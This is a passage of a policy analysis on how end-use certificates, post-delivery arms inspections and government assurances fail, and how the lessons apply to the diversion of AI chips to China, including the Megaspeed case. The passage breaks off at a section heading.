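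Genuine papers can also cover a false destination. In June 2000 the head of state of Côte d'Ivoire signed a certificate for ammunition, and his ambassador in Moscow authenticated it. The head of state later explained that he had agreed to use it to buy for Liberia as well as for his own country. Some of the ammunition stayed in Côte d'Ivoire and most went on to Liberia, in breach of the UN embargo. Checking the signature would not have helped, because the signature was real. (The Ukrainian broker made extra copies too, and on those the ambassador's signature was forged.)

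### What studies of the documents can measure

Conflict Armament Research's *End-User Documentation* looks at a larger number of certificates. The organisation's investigators record weapons found in war zones and ask governments to help trace where they came from. In 2019 it analysed 75 end-use documents that it had received from 15 countries in this way. The documents dated from a 20-year period, and all of them were linked to diverted arms. The organisation called certification practices "deeply inconsistent", and the figures that Domit and colleagues reproduce support this:

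| Information | Result in the 75 documents |
|---|---|
| Name of the exporting company | Clear in 35, partial in 17, missing from 23 |
| Exporter's address | Complete in 14, partial in 10, missing from 51 |
| Contract or order number | Clear in fewer than half |
| Unique reference number | Missing from nearly half of the certificates |
| Pledge not to re-export | Present in almost all, in 19 different wordings |

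The same authority issued two documents, five years apart, with the same reference number. Domit and colleagues attribute problems like this to poor record-keeping rather than fraud, but reused numbers make forgeries harder to spot.

This sample cannot show whether pledges work. Almost all these documents contained one and the arms were diverted anyway, but the sample leaves out every transfer in which the buyer kept the pledge. For the same reason, it cannot show whether missing information predicts diversion. The exporter's name was unclear or absent in 40 of the 75 documents (53%). This would be an excellent warning sign if the figure for successful deliveries were 5%, but useless if it were also 53%. Nobody has published the comparison.

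These studies are good evidence of how certificates fail, but none of them gives a true failure rate. They include only cases where something went wrong. UN experts investigate breaches of embargoes, and UNIDIR says their cases are only a fraction of all diversions. Conflict Armament Research starts with weapons that have already turned up in a war, and Bromley and Griffiths chose their examples to illustrate problems. No one knows how many certificates governments have issued in total. If the 75 documents came from a pool of 1,000, at least 7.5% of certificates failed. If the pool was 100,000, the minimum is 0.075%.

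### Better forms and better checks

The oldest proposal for reform is to standardize the certificates. Exporting states largely agree on what a certificate should contain, and by September 2009, 47 of the 56 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had exchanged samples of their national forms. Licensing officers can check a suspicious certificate against the official sample. Progress elsewhere has been slower. In 2003 the UN Security Council called on West African states to introduce a standard certificate, but as of 2015 UNIDIR knew of no result.

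A standard form works well against missing information because blanks become obvious. It does less to prevent forgery and may even help forgers, who then have only one design to learn. UN experts on Iran found a crude copy of a form that a government had put on its website, and it was a private company that noticed the fraud. When several countries backed standard certificates in the Security Council in 2008, the United States objected that brokers could forge them and that inspections mattered more. The concern about forgery is fair, but inspections are a poor way to identify the broker.

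Bromley and Griffiths describe a different approach in Sweden, which prints its own form on banknote paper to make copying difficult. The exporter has the customer complete the form, and a signed copy goes to the licensing authority through the Swedish embassy in the buyer's country. The embassy's role probably matters more than the paper, because diplomats can ask the ministry there whether the certificate is real before the licensing officer relies on it. An exporting state with no embassy in the country would need another way to check.

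One alternative is an apostille, a certificate under a Hague convention in which an authority in the buyer's country confirms who signed a document and in what capacity. Like an embassy check, it confirms the signature but not whether the signatory is telling the truth.

Checking a certificate against a list of authorised signatories takes even less effort. In 2013 a UN committee asked Libya to bring its arms purchases under control, and Libya named two people who could sign certificates. UN experts later obtained papers signed by others in the defence ministry, which buyers had used to try to procure more than 42 million rounds of ammunition and 65,000 assault rifles. A licensing officer with the list could have rejected these papers in minutes. Checks also need to happen before delivery. The Libyan embassy in the United Arab Emirates received a certificate for approval in another deal,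 for 15,000 pistols, and asked the seller to cancel because the interior ministry had never authorised the purchase. By then 1,500 pistols had arrived in Libya, and at least one ended up with a jeweller in Tripoli.

Domit and colleagues suggest that treaty members share the names of authorised signatories through a secure online platform. So far, states have used electronic systems mainly to keep records. Several store past certificates in their licensing systems, which should at least let an officer notice a repeated reference number.

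If certificates were fully electronic and the ministry signed each one with a cryptographic key, any change to the text would invalidate the signature, so a broker could not fill in blanks afterwards. A central register could also mark each certificate as used, so that nobody could present it twice. But an official who sells a signature on paper for $200 can sell an electronic one too, and a thief with the key could make perfect forgeries until someone noticed the theft.

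### What a direct promise between governments would change

If the host government of the data centre with 10,000 chips gives its assurance directly to the exporting government, no broker handles the document, and the exporting government knows who made the promise. A trafficker cannot forge the assurance or buy it from a junior official, and no one will mistake a company's pledge for a government's.

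A company will still place the orders, however, and a fraudster who can't forge the assurance can forge a purchase order instead. If somebody orders 500 chips in the name of the data centre's operator, the exporter has to establish that the order is real and that the chips are going to the right building. The host government could confirm each order through its embassy, much as nuclear partners exchange notes before each shipment. That would be practical for a few large deliveries but tedious for hundreds of small ones.

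A direct promise also offers no protection against a government that is part of the scheme. Zaire's government supplied UNITA's brokers with genuine certificates, reportedly for money and diamonds, and would no doubt have confirmed them to any embassy that asked. Governments have also signed genuine pledges and broken them after delivery, which checking a document's authenticity cannot prevent.

An assurance can even be less useful than a certificate if it is vaguer. A properly completed certificate for 5,000 rifles states the goods, the quantity and the end user. Nobody is likely to forge the UAE's general commitment to effective export controls, but an official who found 500 chips missing would have trouble showing that the UAE had broken that commitment.

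## What checks after delivery show about arms recipients

A buyer can submit a genuine and complete end-use certificate for 5,000 rifles and give the rifles away a year later. The supplier usually has to go and look to find out. The United States, Switzerland and Germany send officials to inspect exported arms after delivery. Their results are some of the best evidence of how recipients behave once they have the arms, though the figures need careful reading.

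### Blue Lantern: checks on commercial sales

The US State Department started Blue Lantern in 1990 to check arms that American companies sell abroad under licence. The recipients include foreign companies as well as governments. According to GAO's *Export Controls*, officials pick a case because something about the buyer, the goods or the shipment looks odd, because another office refers it, or because a name matches one on the department's watch list. That list had about 295,000 entries in 2025, and the department shares it with BIS.

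The department then sends a cable with its questions to the US embassy in the buyer's country. Embassy staff write to the host government or the company, and the department recommends that they also visit the site, especially if the company is new. A visit can reveal things a letter may not, such as who really owns a business or how it stores weapons. When the embassy reports back, officials in Washington close the case as favourable or unfavourable. They can also close it as "no action" if, for example, logistical problems prevented the check.

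Some checks take place before the department grants a licence, to confirm that the buyer exists and really ordered the goods. Others take place after shipment, to confirm that the buyer received the goods and is using them as the licence allows. The published totals combine both kinds, so an unfavourable result may mean only that a proposed sale raised doubts, not that anyone broke a promise.

The table draws on summaries of the department's annual reports by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It covers fiscal years 2018 to 2025, except 2023. *Defense Export End-Use Checks Continue to Find Problems* is the source for 2018 and 2019, *Defense Export Checks Find More Problems* for 2020 and 2021, *Defense Export Checks Find Rate of Problems Holding Steady* for 2022, *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* for 2024 and *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* for 2025.

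| Fiscal year | Checks begun | Cases closed | Share unfavourable | Refusals to cooperate | Unauthorised retransfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 466 | 585 | 29% | 68 | 3 |
| 2019 | 187 | 181 | 56% | 4 | 5 |
| 2020 | 272 | 181 | 24% | 5 | 2 |
| 2021 | 281 | 256 | 30% | 29 | 4 |
| 2022 | 305 | 226 | 30% | 25 | 3 |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | 36% | 32 | 4 |
| 2025 | over 390 | over 350 | 27% | 55 | none listed |

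The 2019 row is doubtful because the law firm also gives that year's share as "more than 40 percent", and the number of closed cases is the same as for 2020.

In 2025 the most common reason for an unfavourable result was a refusal to cooperate. Officials also recorded 29 cases of damaging information about the foreign party, 20 in which they could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, 9 in which they could not confirm that the party existed, and 5 of insecure storage. In 2021 the most common reason was damaging information, with 47 cases. A refusal leaves the supplier with only the buyer's word about where the goods are, although it does not prove that they were diverted.

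Retransfers are much rarer. In the six years before 2025 for which the table has figures, officials found 21 retransfers in 1,770 closed cases, or about 1.2%. The State Department apparently does not count these as diversion, because it reported no potential or actual diversion in 2019, 2021 or 2022, even though it found 12 retransfers in those years. Most of the 12 would probably count as diversion under the Small Arms Survey's definition.

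In 2021 the department checked 281 of 19,125 licences and applications, about 1.5%, and chose them because they looked risky, so neither the 1.2% nor the 30% is a failure rate for arms sales in general. Suppose that 2% of all 19,125, about 380, had something wrong with them. If 84 of those were among the 281 checked, the department would report 30% unfavourable, while the rate among the rest would be about 1.6%. A rise from 30% to 36% could mean either that buyers had got worse or that officials had got better at choosing whom to check.

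The regional figures are even less stable:

| Share unfavourable | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 31% | 41% | 22% |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 31% | 36% | 23% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 33% | 55% | 33% |
| South and Central Asia | 50% | 17% | 50% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Western Hemisphere | 0% | 14% | 17% |

South and Central Asia's rate of unfavourable results fell about threefold to 17% in 2024 and then rose again, but this doesn't show that buyers there became more honest and then less so. The region accounted for only 2% of the checks begun that year, or about six, and one bad result in six gives 17%. Europe's figures rest on far more cases, about 100 checks begun in 2024, and its rate that year was above the overall average. The State Department's European region includes more than close allies, but the figures don't support the idea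 that European buyers need no checking. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reached a similar view from an older list of unfavourable cases, obtained under freedom of information law, and warned against relaxing controls even for close allies.

After an unfavourable result, the department may refuse a licence, remove a company from it or add a name to the watch list. It rarely goes further. In 2022 it referred 7 of the 67 unfavourable cases to its compliance office, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*.

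According to the same summary, the State Department suspended its routine checks in Ukraine after Russia invaded in February 2022, and verified transactions by consulting the Ukrainian embassy in Washington. For a time, the buyer's government was vouching for its own country's purchases, at the point when the weapons were hardest to track. Checks inside Ukraine resumed in fiscal 2023, with a limited number of site visits.

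### Golden Sentry: checks on sales between governments

The Pentagon runs a programme called Golden Sentry to monitor arms that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments. The programme is a closer parallel to a diplomatic assurance about chips, because the recipient government signs an agreement directly with the US government. The recipient promises to use the arms only for authorised purposes, to keep them secure, and not to transfer them without permission.

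GAO's *Yemen* (2022) describes two levels of checking under Golden Sentry. Routine monitoring covers all equipment, but lightly. US embassy officers look at American equipment while visiting a base on other business, and must record at least one check a quarter. Enhanced monitoring covers sensitive items, such as certain air-to-air missiles and night vision devices. Once a year, officers must see every such item in the country, compare serial numbers and inspect the security of the storage sites. Because the enhanced checks cover every listed item, their results do not have Blue Lantern's bias towards suspicious cases.

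GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) gives examples of what officers notice. One officer found during a count that some night vision devices were missing. Another always checked the seals on missile containers and, if one was broken, looked for signs of tampering with the missile. A third saw markings on American vehicles that suggested the army had passed them to a unit that wasn't supposed to have them.

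A count shows where an item is on the day of the visit, but not what the owner did with it during the rest of the year. GAO concluded in 2022 that the Pentagon had not designed its monitoring to find weapons used for unauthorised purposes. The Pentagon has told senators that the monitoring programme is not responsible for investigating alleged war crimes, and that the State Department leads on unauthorised use.

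Officials therefore tend to learn of misuse in other ways. In February 2025 the Pentagon's list of possible violations had 158 entries, most of them reported since 2019. Embassy officers had found many of these, but 15 came from the recipients themselves, 12 from news reports or social media, 4 from the Pentagon's own compliance visits and 2 from intelligence. Embassy officers told GAO that some recipients are more willing or able than others to report themselves, so a country with many entries may simply be more honest.

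The list cannot be used to calculate a failure rate either. It omits some incidents that the State Department heard about directly, and its entries range from storage problems to a vehicle in the hands of terrorists. More than 100 countries have received American arms or services, worth $117.9 billion in fiscal 2024 alone, and nobody has worked out how many separate promises to divide the 158 incidents by.

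Even counting weapons is difficult in wartime, so since 2022 the Pentagon has let recipients in dangerous places count their own and report the results, as a supplement to American visits. Where Americans cannot visit, the United States again depends on what the recipient tells it.

Israel is the best-documented example of monitoring that fell behind during a war. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) examined sensitive weapons sent there. According to Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025), in November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the items that required enhanced monitoring, down from 69% before the war in Gaza. The investigators blamed staff shortages and changed conditions in Israel. Israel may well have had every item, but the Pentagon had no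 records to confirm this for more than half of them.

### Swiss and German visits

Switzerland adopted on-site inspections after the United Arab Emirates broke a promise not to pass on Swiss hand grenades. In 2012, some of the grenades turned up with fighters in Syria. An inquiry found that Switzerland had sold them to the UAE in 2003 and 2004, and that the UAE had given some to Jordan. Switzerland froze arms exports to the UAE that summer and lifted the freeze within months.

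It also changed the terms for later buyers. According to SECO, the Swiss economic affairs secretariat, Switzerland has been able since 1 November 2012 to reserve the right, when it licenses an export, to check on site that the buyer still has the arms. In 2024 Swiss inspectors visited Bangladesh, Malta, Croatia, Serbia, Cyprus and India. Malta, Croatia and Cyprus are EU members, so Switzerland does not inspect only buyers with bad reputations. Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* counts about 70 inspections in 42 countries since the programme began, or roughly five a year.

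Inspectors who went to Jordan in February 2025 to check on Swiss arms could verify only slightly more than a third of them. Jordan did not allow them to inspect certain weapons, and there was "no trace" of some individual weapons, according to Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors*. The inspectors could not tell whether Jordan had lost the weapons, passed them on or objected to showing foreigners what its forces carry. SECO wrote that it would consider the result when assessing future Jordanian requests.

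SECO was firmer with a Polish company, UMO SP, which had bought Swiss sniper ammunition in 2023. It concluded that the ammunition had gone to Ukraine in breach of the agreement, and blacklisted the company. Swissinfo's *Polish firm blacklisted for breaching Swiss arms embargo* calls the step unprecedented. SECO was surer of what had happened to the ammunition than it had been in the Jordanian case. But blacklisting one ammunition dealer also does a supplier very little diplomatic harm, while cutting off Jordan would have damaged relations with a government.

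Switzerland may now make fewer inspection visits. On 29 November 2026, 54.3% of voters approved a change to the law on arms exports. Buyers will no longer need Swiss consent in every case before passing weapons on, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). The government can still demand a pledge where neutrality, foreign policy or security requires it. Swissinfo points out that without a pledge, Switzerland has no right to inspect. It would therefore lose its best means of learning where its weapons went, and could not consider a bad inspection result when deciding on the next sale.

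Germany began a similar programme as a pilot in 2015 and made its first visit, to India, in 2017. It concentrates on small arms supplied to governments outside the EU and NATO, which agree in the end-use certificate that inspectors may visit. Inspectors look for the delivered weapons and compare them with the export records. A buyer that has passed weapons on without consent, or that refuses the visit, risks losing future German licences. Leaving allies out saves effort and embarrassment, but it means the German results can't show whether allies keep their pledges better than others do.

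All these visits are limited because the buyer has to let the inspectors in and normally knows they are coming. A visit every few years can catch a buyer that sold its rifles long ago, but not one that lent them to a militia and got them back before the inspectors arrived.

### What happens after an incident

The risk of discovery deters a recipient only if it expects a response. In the United States, the State Department decides whether an incident on the Pentagon's list was a violation, and GAO found the department's investigations haphazard. Of 105 closed cases, 43 had no recorded finding and another 30 had no clear one, so the list gave a clear outcome for only 32. Of the 53 open cases, 23 were more than three years old.

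Some of the neglected cases were serious. In April 2022 the department learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The case was closed in 2024, but the responsible official told GAO that he had not investigated it, although the list gave the missile's serial number. Another case, from February 2020, concerned a military vehicle that had allegedly gone to a terrorist organisation. It was still open five years later, and another official could not remember it.

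Embassy officers also filter what they report. The Pentagon's manual tells them to report every possible violation immediately, but officers in four countries said they might first ask the host to fix a problem such as the wrong lock on a storeroom door. That is sensible for a lock, but a Pentagon official said, more worryingly, that officers might not report badly secured night vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the host country.

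In at least one case, the department investigated whether a recipient was using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes and found no violation because the agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. It told the embassy to clarify those limits. As with India's "peaceful" explosion, the supplier learned how little the promise covered only after the recipient had done something it disliked.

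Under US law, a country that commits a "substantial" violation of its promises can lose its eligibility for further arms until the president determines that the violation has ended and the country has given satisfactory new assurances that it won't happen again. The president can also keep cash sales going by certifying that stopping them would significantly harm American security, though Congress can override that decision.

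The law requires the department to tell Congress promptly when a substantial violation "may have occurred", but officials said they usually waited until they had confirmed one. Between January 2019 and February 2025 they reported three violations and classed all three as not substantial. In two of these, a hostile armed group in the same country was driving vehicles that the United States had supplied. The department took 30 weeks to decide on the second and report it to Congress.

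Some recipients faced consequences. After one unauthorised transfer, the department paused security assistance to the recipient and moved millions of dollars elsewhere. In another case, it wrote to a government that had flown American fighter jets from bases the United States had not approved. But GAO studied 12 incidents more closely and found that officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 recipients during the investigations. GAO picked the incidents for variety rather than at random, and some of the recipients may have done nothing wrong. The officials who approved the sales often could not have known whether they had, because the department had documented its findings in only 2 of the 12 cases. The department has agreed to GAO's recommendations, which include set procedures and deadlines for investigations.

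### Governments that passed weapons on

Saudi Arabia and the UAE buy American arms on condition that they do not pass them on without US consent. In February 2019 CNN reported, in *Sold to an ally, lost to an enemy*, that both countries had given American armoured vehicles and missiles to militias in Yemen, some with extremist links. It also reported that several vehicles had ended up with the Houthis, the rebels both countries were fighting. The Pentagon said it had not authorised any such transfers. Three months later the Trump administration declared an emergency over Iran, which let it sell about $8 billion of arms to the two countries and Jordan without waiting for Congress.

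The totals over a longer period are less one-sided. From fiscal 2015 to 2021, the two countries signed agreements for at least $54.2 billion of American arms and services, according to GAO, but the annual value fell from $14.7 billion in 2018 to $1.5 billion in 2021. The United States also paused certain sales at times, in part because of civilian casualties in Yemen. The pauses had more to do with how the coalition used its weapons than with whom it gave them to. Yet the State Department could not give GAO evidence that it had investigated possible misuse of either country's American equipment.

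The United States has broken such pledges too. Conflict Armament Research, the group that analysed the 75 end-use documents, spent three years recording weapons captured from Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. It reported in 2017 that some had come from factories in eastern Europe, which had sold them to the United States and Saudi Arabia on condition that neither country pass them on without consent. Both apparently gave the weapons to Syrian rebels anyway, and Islamic State then acquired them. One anti-tank weapon went from an EU factory to the United States, then to the Syrian war, and then to Islamic State fighters in Iraq within about two months. An annual count of serial numbers would have been too slow to stop it. No European supplier is known to have cut off either buyer over these transfers.

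The UAE gave grenades to a friendly kingdom, and the United States armed rebels whose cause it supported. Each government apparently put its own aims ahead of its promise to the supplier, and each lost control of where some of the weapons went next.

### Trust in allies

There is a reasonable case for trusting allies more than other buyers. Allies share many of the supplier's aims, talk to its officials every day, and have a long relationship with it to protect. Some also report their own losses. On this view, the supplier should send its few inspectors to buyers it knows less well, as Germany does.

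The retransfer cases count against relying on that trust when the ally is fighting its own war or has partners the supplier would not have chosen. They also suggest that a buyer's importance protects it from punishment. Washington needed Gulf support against Iran, and eastern European governments were very unlikely to stop selling to the country that guaranteed their security. India's return to nuclear trade in 2008 followed the same pattern.

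The evidence for this second claim is weaker than it first appears. GAO attributes the State Department's poor investigations to missing guidance and competing duties, not to favouritism, and an office that loses track of its cases will be lenient with everyone. Separating the two explanations would require comparing similar breaches by important and unimportant buyers, and the department has confirmed too few violations for that. The Pentagon official's account of a fear of upsetting relations is more direct evidence, but it comes from one person and concerns night vision devices, not a major retransfer.

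Even a modest amount of leniency matters, however. In the simple model of the recipient's choice, a penalty of four times the gain deters diversion if the chance of discovery is above 20%. Suppose the recipient expects its supplier to impose that penalty only one time in four. The expected penalty is then

4 × 0.25 = 1,

and the chance of discovery has to exceed

1 / (1 + 1) = 50%.

A supplier that tends to forgive its friends therefore needs to inspect them more, not less.

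This is relevant to the UAE, whose value as an ally helped it win the July 2026 chip rule. The same government transferred Swiss grenades and, according to CNN, American armoured vehicles to third parties. The grenade transfer happened two decades ago, so it is weak evidence about the UAE's controls today. But if 500 of the 10,000 chips went missing in Abu Dhabi, American officials would have to weigh the loss against the whole alliance. They could make a response more credible by committing to it in advance, for example by making the suspension of further deliveries automatic while an investigation is open.

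## What is known about diverted AI chips and rented computing power

No government is publicly known to have broken an assurance about AI chips, but few have given one, and most of those assurances are recent. The known failures involve companies. Some allegedly lied about who would receive the chips, while others rented chips to Chinese customers, which was usually legal until November 2026. Host governments mainly investigated these cases, and they often lacked information that only another country had.

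### How many chips reach China illegally

Every total for smuggled AI chips is an extrapolation from the deals that somebody noticed. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they had to work from press reports and other traces of the trade. The low figure would fill one data centre the size of the running example, and 300,000 chips would fill thirty.

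Comparing these numbers with total sales requires a price. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes an order for 750 servers at $170 million. Servers of this type usually hold eight AI chips, so the price per chip was roughly

170,000,000 ÷ (750 × 8) ≈ $28,000.

At that price, 140,000 chips cost about $4 billion. Nvidia sold about $115 billion of data-centre products in the financial year that ended in January 2025, so the smuggled chips would equal about 3.4% of those sales. The share would be about 0.2% for 10,000 chips and about 7% for 300,000. All three figures would be higher as a share of exports, because Nvidia's total includes sales inside the United States.

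The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that traders had sold at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips in China in the three months after the United States tightened its export controls. At $28,000 each, that is about 35,000 chips, or 140,000 a year, which is almost exactly the middle estimate. The match is partly luck, because many of the chips in the report were newer and more expensive. At twice the price, the yearly rate falls to 70,000.

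### The American prosecutions

Court cases give more exact quantities, but only for schemes that investigators found, and most of the figures are allegations. The table draws on Gerut and two U.S. Department of Justice press releases, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* and *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) is the source for the broker's guilty plea in the first row.

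| Case | Quantity | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Servers from Supermicro, a US manufacturer | About $2.5 billion of servers bought by a company in South-East Asia in 2024 and 2025, of which at least $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks | A broker pleaded guilty in October 2026; a Supermicro co-founder denies the charges; a third defendant was a fugitive in March 2026 |
| Houston network ("Operation Gatekeeper") | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, exported or nearly exported between October 2024 and May 2025 | A businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; prosecutors charged two other men |
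| Florida front company | 400 older A100 chips allegedly shipped to China; investigators stopped 10 supercomputers and 50 H200 chips | Prosecutors were seeking forfeiture of the 50 chips in May 2026 |
| False buyers in Thailand | Orders for 750 servers and later for another 500; both failed | Police arrested one suspect in March 2026 and two surrendered |

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. The company in South-East Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers in total, but prosecutors have not alleged that all of them went to China. At $28,000 a chip, $510 million would buy about 18,000 chips, or 9,000 if the servers were twice as expensive. If the allegation is true, one group moved about as many chips in a few weeks as the low estimate allows for the whole of 2024. The low estimate is therefore hard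 to believe for 2025, though it could still be right for 2024.

The routes were similar. A buyer in a country that needed no licence placed the order, companies or brokers falsified the papers about the end user or the contents, and the goods travelled on to China. The prosecutors do not describe a government vouching for any of these buyers, so the cases provide little evidence of how well a government's promise would have worked. They do suggest that such a promise would have to deal with smuggling by private parties, because in most of these cases a host government could have kept its word fully while the smugglers used a warehouse on its territory.

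A seller's compliance checks stopped at least one of the schemes, the order for 750 servers, even though the suspects had allegedly faked the buyer's papers. Such checks are a weak defence against the seller's own senior managers. At Supermicro, the people accused of deceiving the compliance team included a co-founder who sat on the board.

Greg Thomas, whose firm monitors grey markets for semiconductors, told Gerut that "the money is just too good". Conspiring to violate export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, but actual sentences can be much shorter. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the year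 to May 2026. At least $347 million of that came from Applied Materials, which sells chip-making equipment, and Cadence, which sells design software, so very little can have come from people who smuggled AI chips.

The Justice Department announced the Houston case on the day President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China, as Axios' *DOJ* (2025) noted. An official described the smuggled chips as a threat to national security while the White House was preparing to allow sales of the same model in return for a 25% cut. Legal sales should make smuggling H200s less profitable, since a buyer who can get a licence has no reason to pay a smuggler. They don't reduce the profit from smuggling more powerful chips that remain banned.

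### Megaspeed

The best-documented dispute about a host country concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers using Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. US authorities suspect it of also shipping chips to China. Renting out the chips was generally legal at the time, but shipping them to China without a licence was not.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports the US government's account, taken from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and, in May 2025, asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents went to Singapore to inspect the company's premises and interview Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took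 over the case as a criminal inquiry. The two departments promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", wording that does not assert that a crime occurred.

*Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, reports that police and customs officers began their own investigation in February 2025 into several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about the purchase of servers. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether they had then gone somewhere else, but could not find out from papers filed in Singapore.

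Singapore says it first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, the day of the US visit. By then, the two governments had both been investigating the company for about four months. Singapore then asked for American help in getting information from Supermicro, which had supplied servers relevant to the case. It raised the matter at a meeting on 7 July and repeated the request several times from September, but by November 2026 it had received only limited help. American prosecutors were probably preparing their own case about Supermicro servers for part of that time, which may explain some of the reluctance.

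In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed any offence over the declarations. They gave her a warning for giving information they judged she knew was inaccurate, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

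On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, so exporters now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules and will normally be refused. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but it did not state that diversion had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Earlier that month it announced that it had hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Because Megaspeed is paying the firm, the count would be more credible if BIS could repeat part of it.

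Megaspeed rented computing power to Chinese companies, and companies under investigation sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia. It is not established that Megaspeed's chips went to China. After about two years, the US government has acted on suspicion but has not published proof.

The case became a political scandal in November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's public statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials. The senior Democrats on two House committees want to know whether Nvidia contacted the investigators, and whether anyone halted the Commerce inquiry before the Justice Department took it over. They asked Commerce Secretary Howard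 Lutnick for records by 1 December. A separate Senate letter urged the Commerce Department to deal with smuggling, remote access and the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already complained that Commerce was late in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed. Trump then suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If he is right, diplomacy was part of the reason for the delay. The arms cases raised the same worry about relations with allies, but here the concern would have been relations with the rival that the controls target.

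### What the host governments promised and enforced

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs states that the country "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", such as the American controls on chips. Singapore does expect companies to take these controls into account, and it will not tolerate fraud to get round them. It has acted on this commitment, which is narrower than the United States might like.

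By 13 November 2026, Singapore had charged five people and six companies in related cases, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The latest charges concern 917 servers bought in 41 transactions, which would hold about 7,300 chips if each had eight. *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026) reports that the main accusation is that the defendants misled Dell, Supermicro and Asus about who would use the servers. Because the offence is lying to a supplier, a company that told the supplier the truth and then sent the servers to China might break American law without breaking this Singaporean one.

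Singapore's position as a billing centre complicates any assurance it might give. In February 2025 a minister told parliament that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia billed other sales to companies there but shipped the goods elsewhere. A promise about chips located in Singapore would not cover those sales, so an exporting country would also need a promise about companies registered there.

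Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit from its trade ministry to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country, but not to import them. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, reports that Megaspeed's affiliate Speedmatrix brings its own servers and chips into Malaysia and installs them in rented data-centre space. The ministry has visited these sites, but after others took the visits as evidence that the company was innocent, it said they were routine monitoring and had cleared nobody. It is now reviewing whether any chips left the country improperly.

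An exit permit works when the exporter declares the goods honestly, but a smuggler will describe them as something else. To notice that 500 chips have gone, Malaysia would need to know how many arrived and then count what is left. Customs declarations could provide the number of arrivals if importers filled them in accurately. An import permit would give the ministry a better figure and a chance to ask who owned the chips before they entered the country.

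The UAE has made the most explicit promise of the three, a commitment to effective export controls. There is little public evidence that it enforces this commitment for AI chips. BIS has praised its system, but outsiders can learn little from that praise about how many suspicious shipments UAE officers have stopped. David Rybicki, a lawyer who handles export cases, told Gerut that goods bound for Russia or China typically pass through third countries such as Turkey or the UAE. His remark gives the UAE a reason to publish its enforcement results, but he was speaking of controlled technology in general, so it is not evidence that AI chips have leaked from Abu Dhabi.

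None of this evidence shows bad faith by Singapore or Malaysia. A government acting in bad faith would be more likely to protect the company or keep inspectors out. Singapore opened its investigation before it knew of the American one, held a suspect's passport and repeatedly asked the United States for evidence. But the records it needed were in other countries and its suspects had left. Malaysia's problem was partly legal, because it did not require permits for chip exports until mid-2025, after many of the alleged shipments. Heavier penalties on either government would not have produced the records Singapore needed, though better information from the United States might have.

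When a government does little and gives little explanation, it is harder to tell whether it lacks capacity or is acting in bad faith. The exporter can easily test this by offering help. A government that lacks customs analysts should welcome a shared list of serial numbers, so refusing one gives the exporter a reason to be suspicious.

### American checks on delivered chips

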